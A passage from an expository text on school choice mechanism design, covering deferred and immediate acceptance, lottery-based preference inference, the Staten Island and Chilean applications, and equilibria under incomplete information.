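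The theorem also assumes marginal full support, which means that among students who share any given ranking of the schools, scores at each school cover the whole range from 0 to 1. This is weaker than full support, which fails under a single lottery because no student can have a number of 0.9 at one school and 0.2 at another. Marginal full support can hold under a single lottery because it applies to each school separately. It can also hold with broad priority classes, which caused problems when students knew their scores, because a lottery within each class fills the gaps between classes. It would fail if every student who liked school a best lived in a's walk zone.

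Theorem 1 states that, under these assumptions, every such equilibrium is asymptotically ex post stable. As the market grows, the share of students who meet the following condition converges in probability to one: given the cutoffs that DA produces, their lists would get them their favourite feasible school at every possible draw of their own scores.

The proof follows the one for known scores, with marginal full support ensuring that the limiting market has only one stable assignment. With a lottery, it is harder to show that careless lists cause some students a loss that does not shrink as the market grows. A student who leaves out her best feasible school loses for certain if she knows her score, but only at some draws if she faces a lottery. If those draws became ever rarer in larger markets, her expected loss would vanish, and her list would be possible in a robust equilibrium. The restrictions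 on priorities prevent this.

As with known scores, a corollary justifies using truthful lists to forecast assignments after a reform. The corollary and the theorem both require DA to be strategy-proof, at least in practice, so any limit on list length must bind for at most a few students.

### From lists to preferences

By the theorem, a student gets her favourite feasible school at the draw that happened and at nearly all the others that could have happened. Che, Hahm and He turn this into a procedure for interpreting the lists students submit, which they call the transitive extension of preferences from stability.

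1. Simulate the lottery. Draw new numbers, run DA on the lists that students actually submitted, and calculate the cutoffs. For each student, record which schools were feasible and which of them stood highest on her list. Repeat this many times. If the uncertainty comes from an exam, simulate scores from a statistical model based on, for instance, earlier grades.
2. For each set of feasible schools that came up, record that she prefers the school she got to every other school in the set.
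3. Join these comparisons by transitivity. If she prefers x to y and y to z, record that she prefers x to z.

Their example has six schools, here labelled A to F. A student submits the list A-B-C-D, and the simulations produce four feasible sets.

| Feasible schools | Probability | School she gets | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.40 | A | A over B |
| D, E | 0.30 | D | D over E |
| C, D, E | 0.25 | C | C over D, C over E |
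| A, D | 0.05 | A | A over D |

Since she prefers A to D and D to E, she also prefers A to E. That makes six of the 15 possible comparisons. Under weak truth-telling, the same list would imply 14, all except the one between E and F, the two schools she left out.

The procedure does not infer that she prefers A to C, although her list puts A first. The two schools are never both feasible, so listing them in the other order would not have changed her assignment. The procedure also infers nothing about F, which is never feasible. Che, Hahm and He prove that the procedure finds exactly the comparisons that follow from stability at the simulated draws combined with transitivity.

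Simulating many draws is better than using only the draw that took place, because that draw could be a very unlikely result that the student had reasonably ignored. If the actual lottery numbers are unavailable, researchers who relied on a single draw would have to simulate it, and they could pick one that suited their conclusions.

### How much attention do students pay to unlikely draws?

In a real, finite market, students may also ignore draws that are possible but unlikely. The feasible set {A, D} comes up only 5% of the time, so the student may not have thought about it. Che, Hahm and He therefore introduce an attention parameter τ, a percentage between 0 and 100. (It is unrelated to the τ in the analysis of known scores, which denoted the minimum probability of truthful play.) The researcher ranks a student's feasible sets from most to least likely and keeps them as long as their total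 probability does not exceed τ, but always keeps the most likely set, even if its probability alone exceeds τ.

| τ | Feasible sets used | Comparisons inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | {A, B} | A over B |
| 70 to just under 95 | Also {D, E} | Also D over E |
| 95 to just under 100 | Also {C, D, E} | Also C over D, C over E |
| 100 | Also {A, D} | Also A over D, A over E |

Raising τ never removes a comparison, and even at τ = 100 all the inferred comparisons would also follow from weak truth-telling. The researcher can therefore use τ to set how much of the list to treat as truthful, from very little to all of it.

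This way of discarding draws is simple, but it does not quite match the theory. A robust equilibrium limits a student's expected loss, which depends on both the probability of the draw and how much she cares which school she gets. A student might think hard about a 5% chance at a school she loves and pay little attention to a 30% chance of having to choose between two schools she likes about equally. Under the parameter τ, the second case counts as more reliable evidence.

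To choose τ from the data, Che, Hahm and He first estimate preferences using only each student's most likely feasible set, and assume that those estimates are sound. They then estimate preferences under weak truth-telling and test whether the two sets of estimates differ by more than chance would explain. If the difference is small enough to be chance, they choose weak truth-telling, because it uses the most information. Otherwise, they repeat the test with τ = 100, then 90, and so on, and stop at the first value that passes.

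The test used simulated markets with 1,000 students and 12 schools, in which the true preferences were known. There were 100 markets for each of three kinds of behaviour.

| | Everyone truthful | Some skip or misplace schools that are out of reach | Some also skip schools where their chance is below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who make mistakes | 0% | 74.4% | 74.4% |
| Students whose lists satisfy weak truth-telling | 100% | 27.0% | 28.8% |
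| Students at their favourite feasible school | 100% | 100% | 96.2% |
| Most frequent choice of the test | Weak truth-telling (94 of 100) | τ = 100 (87 of 100) | τ = 80 (68 of 100) |

In the simulation, which used τ in steps of 20, the test never chose weak truth-telling when students made mistakes, and it usually stopped at a sensible value of τ. However, the test assumes the researcher has the right formula for preferences. With a wrong formula, two sets of estimates could differ even if every student had been truthful.

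### Staten Island

Che, Hahm and He applied the procedure to public high school admissions on Staten Island, the most isolated of New York City's five boroughs. In the main round for 2016–17, 3,731 students applied to 50 programmes at nine schools. New York uses DA, and about 68% of the island's programmes break ties at random, all using the same lottery number for each student. Students could list up to 12 programmes, but they listed only four on average and about 3% listed all 12, so the limit hardly mattered.

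The researchers divided the students into eight groups and estimated each group's preferences separately. The test rejected weak truth-telling in all eight. The table shows the value of τ that it selected instead for each group, with the number of students in brackets. "Low-income" means eligible for free or reduced-price school lunches.

| | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| Neither Black nor Hispanic, not low-income | 70 (710) | 100 (743) |
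| Neither Black nor Hispanic, low-income | 40 (471) | 20 (455) |
| Black or Hispanic, not low-income | 70 (178) | 80 (136) |
| Black or Hispanic, low-income | 50 (545) | 20 (493) |

Income seems to matter much more than ethnicity. Every low-income group has a lower τ than every group that is not low-income, which suggests that poorer families more often overlook possibilities that could have affected them. The values for the two smallest groups deserve less weight, since a test on fewer than 200 students may fail to detect mistakes. But sample size cannot explain low-income students' generally lower values, because a smaller sample makes the test more likely to accept a high τ.

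The programmes that students left off their lists are further evidence against weak truth-telling, which implies that a student prefers every programme she lists to every one she leaves off. On average, the unlisted programmes that an applicant could not have got into at any draw had the most high-achieving students. The programmes she listed came next, and the unlisted programmes she had some chance of getting into had the fewest. We would expect this pattern if students skip good programmes because they have no chance of admission.

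Estimates based on weak truth-telling also reproduce the actual assignments less accurately than estimates using the selected values of τ. Black and Hispanic students were in programmes where, on average, 34.2% of students were white. The weak truth-telling estimates were 2.6 percentage points below this figure, while those using the selected values of τ were 1.3 points below it. The improvement was smaller for other students.

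The researchers then simulated three reforms that New Yorkers had been debating as ways to desegregate the schools. The first ended academic screening, the second ended priority for students who live near a school, and the third ended all priorities and left everything to the lottery. Under the existing rules, Black and Hispanic students went to programmes where on average 57% of students were Black or Hispanic, compared with 31% for everyone else, a gap of 26 percentage points. Che, Hahm and He (2023) reported in the first version of the study that ending all priorities would narrow this gap by 2 points under the selected estimates, but by only half as much under the estimates that assume weak truth-telling.

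Estimates based on weak truth-telling understate the effect because they count programmes left off a student's list as disliked, even when the existing priorities excluded that student. This error matters less here than it might elsewhere, because 24 of the 26 points remain even under the better estimates. The forecast effects on the gaps in family income and test scores are also larger under the selected estimates, but they are modest in every case.

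The researchers suggest that where families live is the main obstacle. Black and Hispanic students on Staten Island are concentrated in areas where the schools already have many Black, Hispanic and low-income students, and they seem less willing to travel. The average journey to school is 2.3 miles. White and Asian boys who were not low-income would travel an extra 0.45 miles for a programme where the share of high achievers in mathematics was 10 percentage points higher, while low-income Black and Hispanic boys would travel only an extra 0.10 miles.

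The simulations keep each programme's characteristics as they were before the reform, so the 2-point reduction measures whether Black and Hispanic students would move to programmes that had fewer such students before the reform. It leaves out how those moves would change who their classmates are, and any later response by families who dislike the change. The comparison between the forecasts based on weak truth-telling and on the selected estimates is more reliable than either forecast alone, because both use the same simplification.

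### Believing more of the list

Kapor, Karnani and Neilson (2024) also try to use only the trustworthy part of a student's list, but they treat more of it as trustworthy. According to Che, Hahm and He, they assume that a student truthfully ranks the programmes that could be feasible for her and that she lists above the best programme she is clearly certain to get into. They assume nothing about how she treats programmes that are out of reach.

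Kapor, Karnani and Neilson's assumption can fail under a single lottery. Add a fourth school, d, to the example with cutoffs of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, and let it have room for everyone. A student prefers b to c to a to d but submits b-a-c-d. She gets the same assignment as she would by listing her true preferences, since b is feasible whenever a is. Both a and c are sometimes feasible, and she lists both above d, where she is certain of a place. The assumption therefore implies, wrongly, that she prefers a to c. Under the transitive-extension procedure, her list reveals that she prefers b to the other three schools and c to d, but not how she ranks a against c.

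Che, Hahm and He object that the assumption has no clear theoretical basis and that it excludes cases where students rank feasible schools in the wrong order. The strength of the first objection depends on how likely students are to exploit such details of the lottery, deliberately or by accident. A student who has never noticed that school a cannot matter to her may rank every school within reach truthfully. In that case, Kapor, Karnani and Neilson's approach makes better use of her list.

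### Bounds when lists are short

Neither theorem about robust equilibrium applies if students cannot list all the schools they want. In Chile's centralised college admissions, for example, applicants can list at most ten programmes. Although only about one applicant in ten lists all ten, Che, Grenet and He report a survey by Larroucau and Rios in which only 43% of applicants said they had ranked their true favourite. *Robust Counterfactuals in Centralized Schools Choice Systems* (Li and Mourifié, 2025) develops a method for such cases and applies it to Chile.

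Li and Mourifié start from the feasible sets that a student thinks could occur, which they call her consideration set. One list dominates another if it does at least as well in every feasible set she considers and strictly better in at least one. They assume that every student submits an undominated list, which they call a robust undominated strategy. The definition needs no probabilities, so it resembles the analysis of a designer who knows only what is possible, except that here the possibilities are those the student considers.

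Two familiar assumptions are special cases. If the student considers only the feasible set that actually occurs, she only has to secure her favourite school in it, which is stability. If she thinks any combination of schools could be feasible, she has to avoid every list that is dominated in the ordinary sense.

A researcher cannot observe the consideration set, but past cutoffs, the student's scores and the experience of similar students may show that she must have considered certain feasible sets. The method needs only these sets. Suppose she had room left on her list, and that in one of these sets, B, her list would have placed her in programme x although she preferred programme y, which was also in B. She could have added y to her list, if it was missing, and ranked the whole list in her true order of preference. The new list would never have done worse and would have done better in B,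 so the old list was dominated. It follows that she prefers x to every other programme in B.

This argument can fail if her list is full, because she may have left y out for lack of space. If she would accept every programme she listed, the researcher can infer only that she prefers each of them to having no place, and that she prefers x to the other *listed* programmes in B. If she would turn down one of them, she could have used its slot for y, so the first argument applies.

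Li and Mourifié illustrate this with six programmes and a student who can list only four. Her true preferences are 1-2-3-4-5, and she would rather have no place than go to 6. She submits 2-3-4-5. The researcher knows that she considered the feasible sets {6}, {5, 6}, {4, 5, 6} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. If all her listed programmes are acceptable to her, the list reveals that she prefers 3 to 4 to 5 to no place, and 2 to no place. It does not reveal whether she prefers 2 to 3, because 2 is in none of those sets. If she had a spare slot on her list, it reveals that she prefers 3 to 4 to 5 to no place to 6, and nothing about 2. Her true preferences are consistent with both possibilities, and the researcher has to allow for either.

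Most researchers would now fill the gaps with a formula for preferences, as Che, Hahm and He did for Staten Island. Li and Mourifié object in particular to the common assumption that scores are unrelated to tastes among students with the same observed characteristics. Perseverance or an interest in engineering could raise a student's mathematics score and also make her want to study engineering. The choices of high-scoring applicants would then be a poor guide to what low-scoring applicants would choose if they had the chance.

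They therefore leave the gaps open and ask which assignments could be stable after a reform, given everything that students might prefer. Let d_ij be 1 if student i goes to programme j and 0 otherwise, and let q_j be the number of places at j. For every student and every programme, a stable assignment must satisfy

q_j d_ij + q_j Σ_l d_il + Σ_h d_hj ≥ q_j,

where l runs over the programmes that student i might prefer to j, and h over the students with higher scores at j. The first term equals q_j if she is at j, and the second equals q_j if she is somewhere she might like better. If neither holds, the third term has to reach q_j on its own, which means that students with higher scores fill the programme and she has no justified complaint. Among all the assignments that satisfy these conditions, a computer can find the largest and smallest possible value of, say, the gap between the numbers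 of men and women admitted to engineering.

With 10,000 students and 1,000 programmes, this would require 10 million variables and more than 410 gigabytes of memory. Li and Mourifié make the problem manageable with a version of DA that works with incomplete preferences. It calculates the highest and lowest cutoffs each programme could have after the reform, which shows that many pairings of students and programmes are either impossible or certain. In the Chilean application, this eliminated about 98% of the variables.

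The application concerns the shortage of women in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Chilean programmes rank applicants by a weighted average of exam results and school grades, and exams typically carry 60–80% of the weight. Men do better in most exams, while women tend to have better grades. Li and Mourifié examined two reforms, one that moved weight from exams to grades and one that compared each applicant's exam results only with those of applicants of the same sex. They found that both could reduce the gender gap in admissions to these subjects, and that the effects were larger among students near the top of the score distribution.

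These results need fewer assumptions about preferences than the Staten Island forecasts, but they give a range of outcomes instead of a single estimate. They still assume that the assignment after the reform will be stable, which Li and Mourifié justify with Fack and colleagues' result for large markets. Both methods also require a judgement about what students had in mind when they applied. If a researcher includes a feasible set that a student never considered, Li and Mourifié's method can produce a false conclusion about her preferences, as the transitive-extension procedure can when τ is too high.

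## Rules without a dominant strategy: immediate acceptance and short lists

Under DA with lists of any length, a student can do no better than to submit her true list, whatever the others submit. Under IA, or under DA with a limit on the number of schools she may list, she often has no list that is best in every case. A wide range of possible types can then eliminate every ex post equilibrium, in which case predictions depend on what students believe.

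In an earlier example, IA no longer had an ex post equilibrium once two students might share a first choice. The same can happen when the district knows every student's ranking of the schools but not how strongly she feels about them. *Comparing school choice mechanisms by interim and ex-ante welfare* (Troyan, 2012) gives an example in which three students compete for schools A, B and C, which have one seat each. All three prefer A to B to C. Student 1 has priority at B, and a lottery breaks all other ties. A is worth 1 to everyone and C is worth 0. B is worth v, which for illustration is 0.3 for a low type and 0.9 for a high type.

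Listing C first or second never helps, so each student chooses between the truthful list A-B-C and the list B-A-C. Student 2's expected payoff depends on which lists the other two submit.

| First choices of the others | Student 2 lists A first | Student 2 lists B first |
|---|---|---|
| Both list A | 1/3 + v/6 | v |
| Student 1 lists A, student 3 lists B | 1/2 | v/2 |
| Student 1 lists B, student 3 lists A | 1/2 | 0 |
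| Both list B | 1 | 1/2 |

A low type, including student 1's, should list A first in every row. A high type should list B first only in the row where both of the others list A, since 0.9 is more than 0.48.

Now let the designer's set contain all eight type profiles. A high student 2 has to list B first when the other two students are low, and by symmetry so does a high student 3. A student's list can depend only on her own type, so students 2 and 3 also list B first when they are both high and student 1 is low. They then get 0.45 each, but either could get 0.5 by listing A first instead. So no strategies are best responses at all eight profiles.

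An equilibrium exists again if each student is low with probability p, independently of the others. Listing A first if low and B first if high is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium when p is between about 0.66 and 0.96. Below that range, students 2 and 3 expect too much competition for B to list it first. Above it, student 1's high type can try for A first, because the seat at B will probably still be there if she fails. So even a district that knew every family's ranking could not predict their lists without a good estimate of p.

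### What families have to estimate

Under IA, a student deciding which school to list first has to weigh how much she wants each school against her chance of getting in, which depends on how many others list it first. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) quotes advice to parents to either "find a school you like that is undersubscribed" and list it first, or try for a popular school and list a less popular one second for safety.

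Not all families make these estimates. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006) found that some Boston parents paid close attention to how many places each school had, while others seemed not to. If everyone's preferences are known and some students are always truthful, the strategic students in effect gain priority at each school over the truthful students who don't like that school best.

*A Note on the Strategic Vulnerability of the Boston Mechanism* (2025) points out that Ergin and Sönmez's result that equilibrium assignments under IA are stable does not hold when preferences are private. In Troyan's example, suppose student 2 is high, the others are low, and the lottery favours student 2 at A. She cannot know in advance that she will win the draw, so she lists B first and gets it, although she prefers A and outranks whoever is admitted to A.

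### Why IA can still be better for students

Strategic lists contain information that true lists leave out. *Resolving Conflicting Preferences in School Choice* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda, 2009) gives an example with three students, three single-seat schools and no priorities.

| Value of | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| School 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
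| School 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under DA, all three students submit the same true list and a lottery decides, so each has an expected value of 1/3, which is (0.8 + 0.2)/3 for students 1 and 2 and (0.6 + 0.4)/3 for student 3. Under IA, student 3 lists school 2 first and is certain to get it, which is worth 0.4 to her. The other two then each have an even chance at school 1, which gives them an expected value of 0.4 as well. All three are better off than under DA because student 3, who minds missing school 1 less than the others do, gives up her chance at it.

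The general result covers any number of students who rank the schools identically, with no priorities and with values drawn independently from a known distribution. In every symmetric Bayesian Nash equilibrium of IA, meaning one where students of the same type use the same strategy, each student does at least as well as under DA. Troyan describes a method of proof that is simple in this case. Suppose a student ignores her own values, draws a type at random from the same distribution as everyone else's, and submits the list that this type would submit. Her list is then generated in the same way as every other student's, so her chance of each school is its number of seats divided by the number of students. DA gives her the same chances. Her equilibrium list must be at least as good for her as this random one, and therefore at least as good as DA.

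This argument works for every distribution of values. So if students share the right beliefs and play a symmetric equilibrium, a district could know that IA is at least as good as DA without being able to predict any student's list.

Those are large provisos. Che and colleagues note that nobody knows how far the result extends to students who rank the schools differently, and that it is unclear whether families play equilibrium strategies at all. Students' rankings do tend to be similar, though not identical. In Boston in 2007–08, only 8 of the 26 schools admitting ninth-graders had more first choices than seats. If students had picked their favourites at random, about 22 would have.

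IA may have an advantage for families who do not strategize. In the setting with identical rankings, Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda show that truthful students have a better chance at a popular school under IA than under DA, because strategic students avoid that school. Whether this makes up for their worse chances at the next school down depends on how much they value each school.

### What priorities change

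Student 1's priority at B is enough to overturn the result. In Troyan's example with p = 0.9, high types list B first under IA, and the expected payoffs are as follows.

| | IA | DA |
|---|---|---|
| Student 1, high | 0.900 | 0.933 |
| Student 1, low | 0.532 | 0.533 |
| Student 2 or 3, high | 0.775 | 0.483 |
| Student 2 or 3, low | 0.411 | 0.383 |

Under DA, student 1 can apply to A without giving up her priority at B. She gets A a third of the time and B otherwise, so her high type's expected utility is 1/3 + (2/3 × 0.9) = 0.933. Under IA, she must rank B first to be sure of it, which gives up any chance at A. The other two students gain from IA, and their high types gain much more than student 1 loses.

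Troyan proves a general version of this result. If some student is sure of a place at one school when she lists it first, but not at another, then there are possible types, and probabilities for them, such that some types do strictly better under DA than in any equilibrium of IA. Walk zones and sibling priority will often create such students. Making priorities private does not rule this out. In a second example, each student has priority at B with probability 1/3, and only she knows whether she has it. High types with priority still prefer DA if B is worth between about 0.72 and 0.80 to them.

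IA again has the advantage if we judge the rules before students know their values or their priorities. Every student then expects to do at least as well in any symmetric equilibrium of IA as under any strategy-proof rule that treats students alike. This holds for any priority classes, but it still requires all students to rank the schools identically. Troyan suggests that this is the right viewpoint for a district choosing a rule for many years. It will be harder to persuade families who already live next door to a good school, and those are the families who will attend the public hearing.

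If everyone were truthful, IA's advantage would be modest. Ortega (2026), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Immediate and Deferred Acceptance*, studies markets with n students, n single-seat schools and preferences drawn at random. He proves that under both rules the average student gets a school ranked about log n on her list, so the ratio of the two averages tends to one. But convergence is slow, and in simulations with 10,000 students the average rank was still 8.44 under IA and 9.74 under DA. The stronger case for IA is that strategic students reveal how much they care, and Ortega cites three empirical studies as evidence that switching from IA to DA would reduce welfare in practice.

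### Short lists under DA

Limiting the length of lists brings some of the same guesswork into DA. *Constrained School Choice with Incomplete Information* models students who can list at most ℓ schools. Each student draws a type from a publicly known distribution, and her type determines how much she values each school and her score there. The hard part for her is deciding which schools to list, since she can then do no better than rank them in her true order.

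A symmetric equilibrium always exists, though students may have to randomize. All equilibria lead to the same assignment if students know each other's types and the market is α-reducible, meaning that any group of students and schools contains a student and a school that rank each other first within the group. A common exam guarantees this, because the top scorer in any group and her favourite school there form such a pair. The student in such a pair can secure her favourite school by listing it, so she gets it in every equilibrium. We then remove her and her seat and repeat the argument with everyone else.

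The argument fails when types are uncertain. Take three students and three equally good schools with one seat each, where a common exam decides priority. Each student knows her own score t, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and can list two schools. If everyone picks two schools at random, a student misses out when both of the others outscore her and take the two seats she asked for, which happens with probability (1 − t)²/3. If they all instead treat school 3 as the safe option and list it second, after either school 1 or school 2, the probability falls to (1 − t)²/4. Both are equilibria, and nothing about the schools themselves determines which will occur. Some student ends up without a place a third of the time in the first equilibrium and a quarter of the time in the second.

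There can also be infinitely many equilibria. Suppose two students each apply to one of two schools, and each school has one seat. A student's type is a pair of numbers (x, y), each between 0 and 1. School 1 is worth 1 + x to her and school 2 is worth 1 + y. Her score is y at school 1 and x at school 2, so the more she values one school, the higher she scores at the other.

Suppose first that the only possible types are those with x + y = 1, all equally likely. In one equilibrium, both students apply to the school they prefer. In another, both apply to the school where they score higher. A student with x = 0.75 expects about 1.31 in the first equilibrium and 0.94 in the second. There is a continuum of equilibria between these two.

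Now let every pair (x, y) be possible and equally likely. There are still infinitely many equilibria, but each type of student expects the same payoff, (1 + x)(1 + y)/2, in all of them. The wider range of types determines students' expected payoffs but not their applications, much as it did in large markets. One reason may be that conflicts between stable assignments are rarer, since the probability that the market has two stable assignments falls from 1/2 to 1/6. But this is a single example, and the case of three identical schools shows that a continuous range of types does not always have this effect.

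### Hidden and revealed lottery numbers

A district that uses a lottery can also decide how much to tell students before they apply. Since 2022, New York City has revealed lottery numbers before the application deadline. Naghizadeh and Wang (2026) ask whether this helps when lists are short in *The Double-Edged Sword of Information*.

In their model, n students apply to n schools with one seat each, and each student can list only one school. Each student has one lottery number, which all schools use, so she gets the school she applied to unless someone with a better number applied there too. Types are drawn independently from a known distribution, and each student's values for the schools add up to 1. Students know nothing about their numbers under the hidden policy and know them exactly under the revealed policy. A district can also choose a policy in between, such as telling each student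 which tenth of the lottery numbers hers is in.

Their first example has three students and three schools.

| | School 1 | School 2 | School 3 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective type | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Flexible type | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.2 |

When students know their numbers, the student with the best number applies to school 1, the next to school 2 and the last to school 3. If the numbers are hidden, all selective students apply to school 1. A flexible student has a 41% chance of getting into school 1 and an 81% chance of getting into school 2, which makes school 2 slightly better for her (0.277 against 0.269). Nobody applies to school 3. The table also includes a policy under which students learn only whether they have one of the two best numbers.

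| | Hidden | Partly revealed | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who get a place | 49% | 67% | 100% |
| Total value to students | 1.13 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

Total value is highest when the numbers are hidden, even though half the students get no place. This is because flexible students then leave school 1 to selective students, who care far more about it. A flexible student who knows she has the best number takes the seat herself.

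### Does hiding the lottery settle what students do?

With hidden numbers, there is either one symmetric equilibrium or infinitely many, and with two students and two schools there is exactly one. When there are many, the probability that a randomly chosen student applies to a given school is the same in all of them, because extra applications make a school harder to get into and so less attractive. These probabilities determine how many students get places and the total value, so both are the same in every symmetric equilibrium.

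Who applies where can still vary between equilibria. In an example with two equally likely types, one equilibrium has all students of the first type apply to school 1, while the second type splits evenly between schools 1 and 2. In another, the two types swap roles. The probability that a randomly drawn student applies to a given school is the same in both equilibria, and every student is indifferent between the two schools.

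With revealed numbers, the equilibrium is unique if all students rank the schools identically and students who are indifferent follow that common ranking. The student with number i then applies to school i. Without a rule for breaking indifference, results can differ. For example, if the student with the best number likes two schools equally, her choice may determine whether the next student gets the school he loves. The hidden policy, unlike the revealed one, makes the totals independent of how indifferent students choose.

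But all this assumes a given distribution of types that every student knows. In the three-student example, suppose the probability of a selective type is 0.78 instead of 0.80. A flexible student would then prefer school 1 if all the other flexible students applied to school 2, so in equilibrium some of them apply to school 1. Hiding the lottery removes one source of variation in students' behaviour but makes their beliefs about each other matter more. With a common ranking and revealed numbers, students need no beliefs about types.

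Giving students less information can make results better or worse. If all students rank the schools identically, revealing the numbers fills every seat, while hiding them fills at most about 63% in a large market and sometimes only one seat. If rankings differ, hiding the numbers can fill slightly more seats than revealing them. For total value, hiding can be better by a factor that grows like log n when rankings are identical and like √n when they differ. Revealing can be better by at most a factor of 2 when rankings are identical, and by a factor that grows no faster than (log n)² when they differ. These are extreme cases constructed by Naghizadeh and Wang, so they show what is possible rather than what is typical. Revealing partial information can be better than both policies, worse than both, or in between.

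Real students list more than one school, so Naghizadeh and Wang also simulated longer lists, with half the schools in a better tier. When half the students were selective and the other half were flexible, meaning they only slightly preferred the better tier, revealing the numbers mostly lowered total value. It helped flexible students a little and hurt selective ones a lot. When all students were flexible, it raised total value. Both effects generally shrank as lists grew longer, and they vanish when students can rank every school. New York lifted its limit of 12 choices for students entering school in autumn 2025, but lists there are still short in practice because students are unlikely to research and rank hundreds of schools.

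### Comparing rules without beliefs

If students' lists depend on beliefs that the district does not know, the district can still assess how much incentive each rule gives students to misreport. *Robustness to manipulations in school choice* (Nesterov, Rospuskova and Rubtcova, 2024) proposes a measure that needs no probabilities. Given the priorities, the number of seats and one student's true preferences, a school is strategically accessible to her if, for some combination of the other students' lists, a false list would get her into that school and she prefers it to what her true list would get her. If no school is strategically accessible, her true list is a dominant strategy.

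Rule A is harder to manipulate than rule B if every school that is strategically accessible to a student under A is also accessible to that student under B, and B makes an extra school accessible in at least one case. The first condition must hold for every student, every true preference and every set of priorities and capacities.

Their example compares IA with lists of two schools and IA with lists of three. There are three students and three single-seat schools, and every school ranks student 3 first, student 1 second and student 2 last. Student 1 prefers school 1, then school 2, then school 3. If she lists schools in that order, then under either list length she might lose school 1 to student 3 and find that student 2 has already taken school 2, which she could have had by listing it first. School 2 is therefore strategically accessible. If she can list only two schools, a truthful list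 might also leave her without a place when she could have had school 3, so school 3 is accessible too. That cannot happen with three choices, so the longer list reduces her accessible schools from two to one.

Nesterov and colleagues prove that longer lists make both IA and DA harder to manipulate, and that DA is harder to manipulate than IA when both allow the same number of choices and that number is at least two. IA with a longer list cannot be ranked against DA with a shorter list of at least two schools, because switching from IA to DA makes manipulation harder but shortening the list makes it easier. The paper also ranks the "parallel" rules used for Chinese college admissions, which run DA on a few choices at a time and make those admissions final before moving on. The more choices in each batch, the harder the rule is to manipulate. By 2012, 28 of China's 31 provinces had moved from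 IA to a parallel rule.

Chicago's selective high schools replaced IA with DA in 2009, keeping a limit of four choices, and raised the limit to six in 2010. In *Comparing School Choice and College Admission Mechanisms*, Bonkoungou and Nesterov (2019) use a similar measure that does not fix the student's own preferences. They simplify the system to ten schools with 400 seats each and a single priority order. Under IA, only the top 400 students could be truthful without risk. With DA and four choices, the top 1,600 could, because the students ahead of them cannot fill all four schools on their lists. With six choices, the number rises to 2,400.

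The measure ignores how likely an opportunity is, so it treats a school as accessible whether the opportunity would arise half the time or almost never. It also assumes that the student knows the priorities and capacities but nothing about what others want, whereas real families may be unsure how many seats there are and still have a fair idea which schools are popular. Nesterov and colleagues add that an ideal measure would capture how many students other people's misreports might hurt, and by how much, and that no existing measure does so.

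It also doesn't show whether students are better off. In Troyan's example, student 2 has no strategically accessible school under DA, while under IA she can get B by listing it first. Her high type has an expected payoff of 0.775 under IA and only 0.483 under DA.

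## When uncertainty adds equilibria instead of removing them

So far, we have assumed that only students choose what to report and that they know which schools they like. These assumptions don't always hold. Hospitals that hire newly qualified doctors through a clearinghouse also rank the applicants, and many parents do not know which local schools are good. In both settings, uncertainty can create unstable equilibria that would not exist if everyone knew everything.

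DA makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy only for the side that applies. The expected-loss argument relied on the true list weakly dominating the alternatives, so it does not apply to employers or schools that receive applications and can misreport how they rank the applicants.

### Two workers who make the same bet

Alvin Roth showed in 1989 that when both sides are uncertain about preferences, there may be no rule that produces a stable assignment at every possible profile. The profiles he used had several stable assignments, which is a well-known reason for participants to misreport their preferences. Fernandez, Rudov and Yariv (2021), in *Centralized Matching with Incomplete Information*, remove that reason by studying markets with exactly one stable assignment at each profile.

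In the main model, firms apply to workers. Firms report their preferences truthfully, which is a dominant strategy for them. Workers know their own preferences but not the firms'. The example below has two equally likely states, which differ only in whom firm 2 ranks second. The numbers are what each job is worth to the worker, and having no job is worth 0.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
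| Firm 1 | Worker 1 | Worker 3 | Worker 2 |
| Firm 2 in state 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 1 | Worker 3 |
| Firm 2 in state 2 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Worker 1 |
| Firm 3 | Worker 3 | Worker 2 | Worker 1 |
| Workers 1 and 3 | Firm 2 (5) | Firm 1 (2) | Firm 3 (1) |
| Worker 2 | Firm 1 (5) | Firm 2 (2) | Firm 3 (1) |

If everyone is truthful, each firm applies to a different worker and DA ends after one round, with worker 1 at firm 1, worker 2 at firm 2 and worker 3 at firm 3. This is the only stable assignment in either state, so the workers know what it is.

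Now suppose workers 1 and 3 both leave firm 1 off their lists. After they turn it down, firm 1 applies to worker 2, who drops firm 2 for it. Firm 2 then applies to its second choice. In state 1 this is worker 1, who accepts. In state 2 it is worker 3, who drops firm 3, and firm 3 ends up with worker 1.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Average payoff | Payoff if all are truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 | 3 | 2 |
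| Worker 2 | Firm 1 | Firm 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Worker 3 | Firm 3 | Firm 2 | 3 | 1 |

This outcome is unstable in both states. Firm 1 and worker 3 would rather have each other than their assigned partners in state 1, as would firm 1 and worker 1 in state 2. The lists are still an equilibrium. If worker 1 put firm 1 back on her list, she would get it in both states, and her payoff would fall from 3 to 2. Worker 3 faces the same choice, and worker 2 already has her favourite firm.

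The equilibrium depends on the workers' uncertainty. If worker 3 knew that the state was 1, she would claim firm 1, and the equilibrium would no longer hold. Workers 1 and 3 each lose 1 in one state and gain 3 in the other by leaving out firm 1, so the equilibrium would survive small changes in the payoffs. With these payoffs, it exists whenever the probability of state 1 is between 1/4 and 3/4. It also exists at more lopsided probabilities if the workers value their favourite firms highly enough.

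The example has two more unstable equilibria, and all three workers do better on average in each of them than in the stable assignment. In one of them, worker 3 has no job in state 1. By contrast, when everyone knows everyone's preferences, the same people are unmatched in every stable assignment.

Letting the workers apply to the firms would restore the stable outcome here, because the workers would then have a dominant strategy and the firms know the state. But swapping the two sides' roles gives an example in which students apply and schools, which are uncertain, misreport. A designer may not know which side is better informed. Fernandez and colleagues also show that rules that choose a compromise between the two sides' favourite stable assignments can have unstable equilibria.

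### Markets with only one outcome

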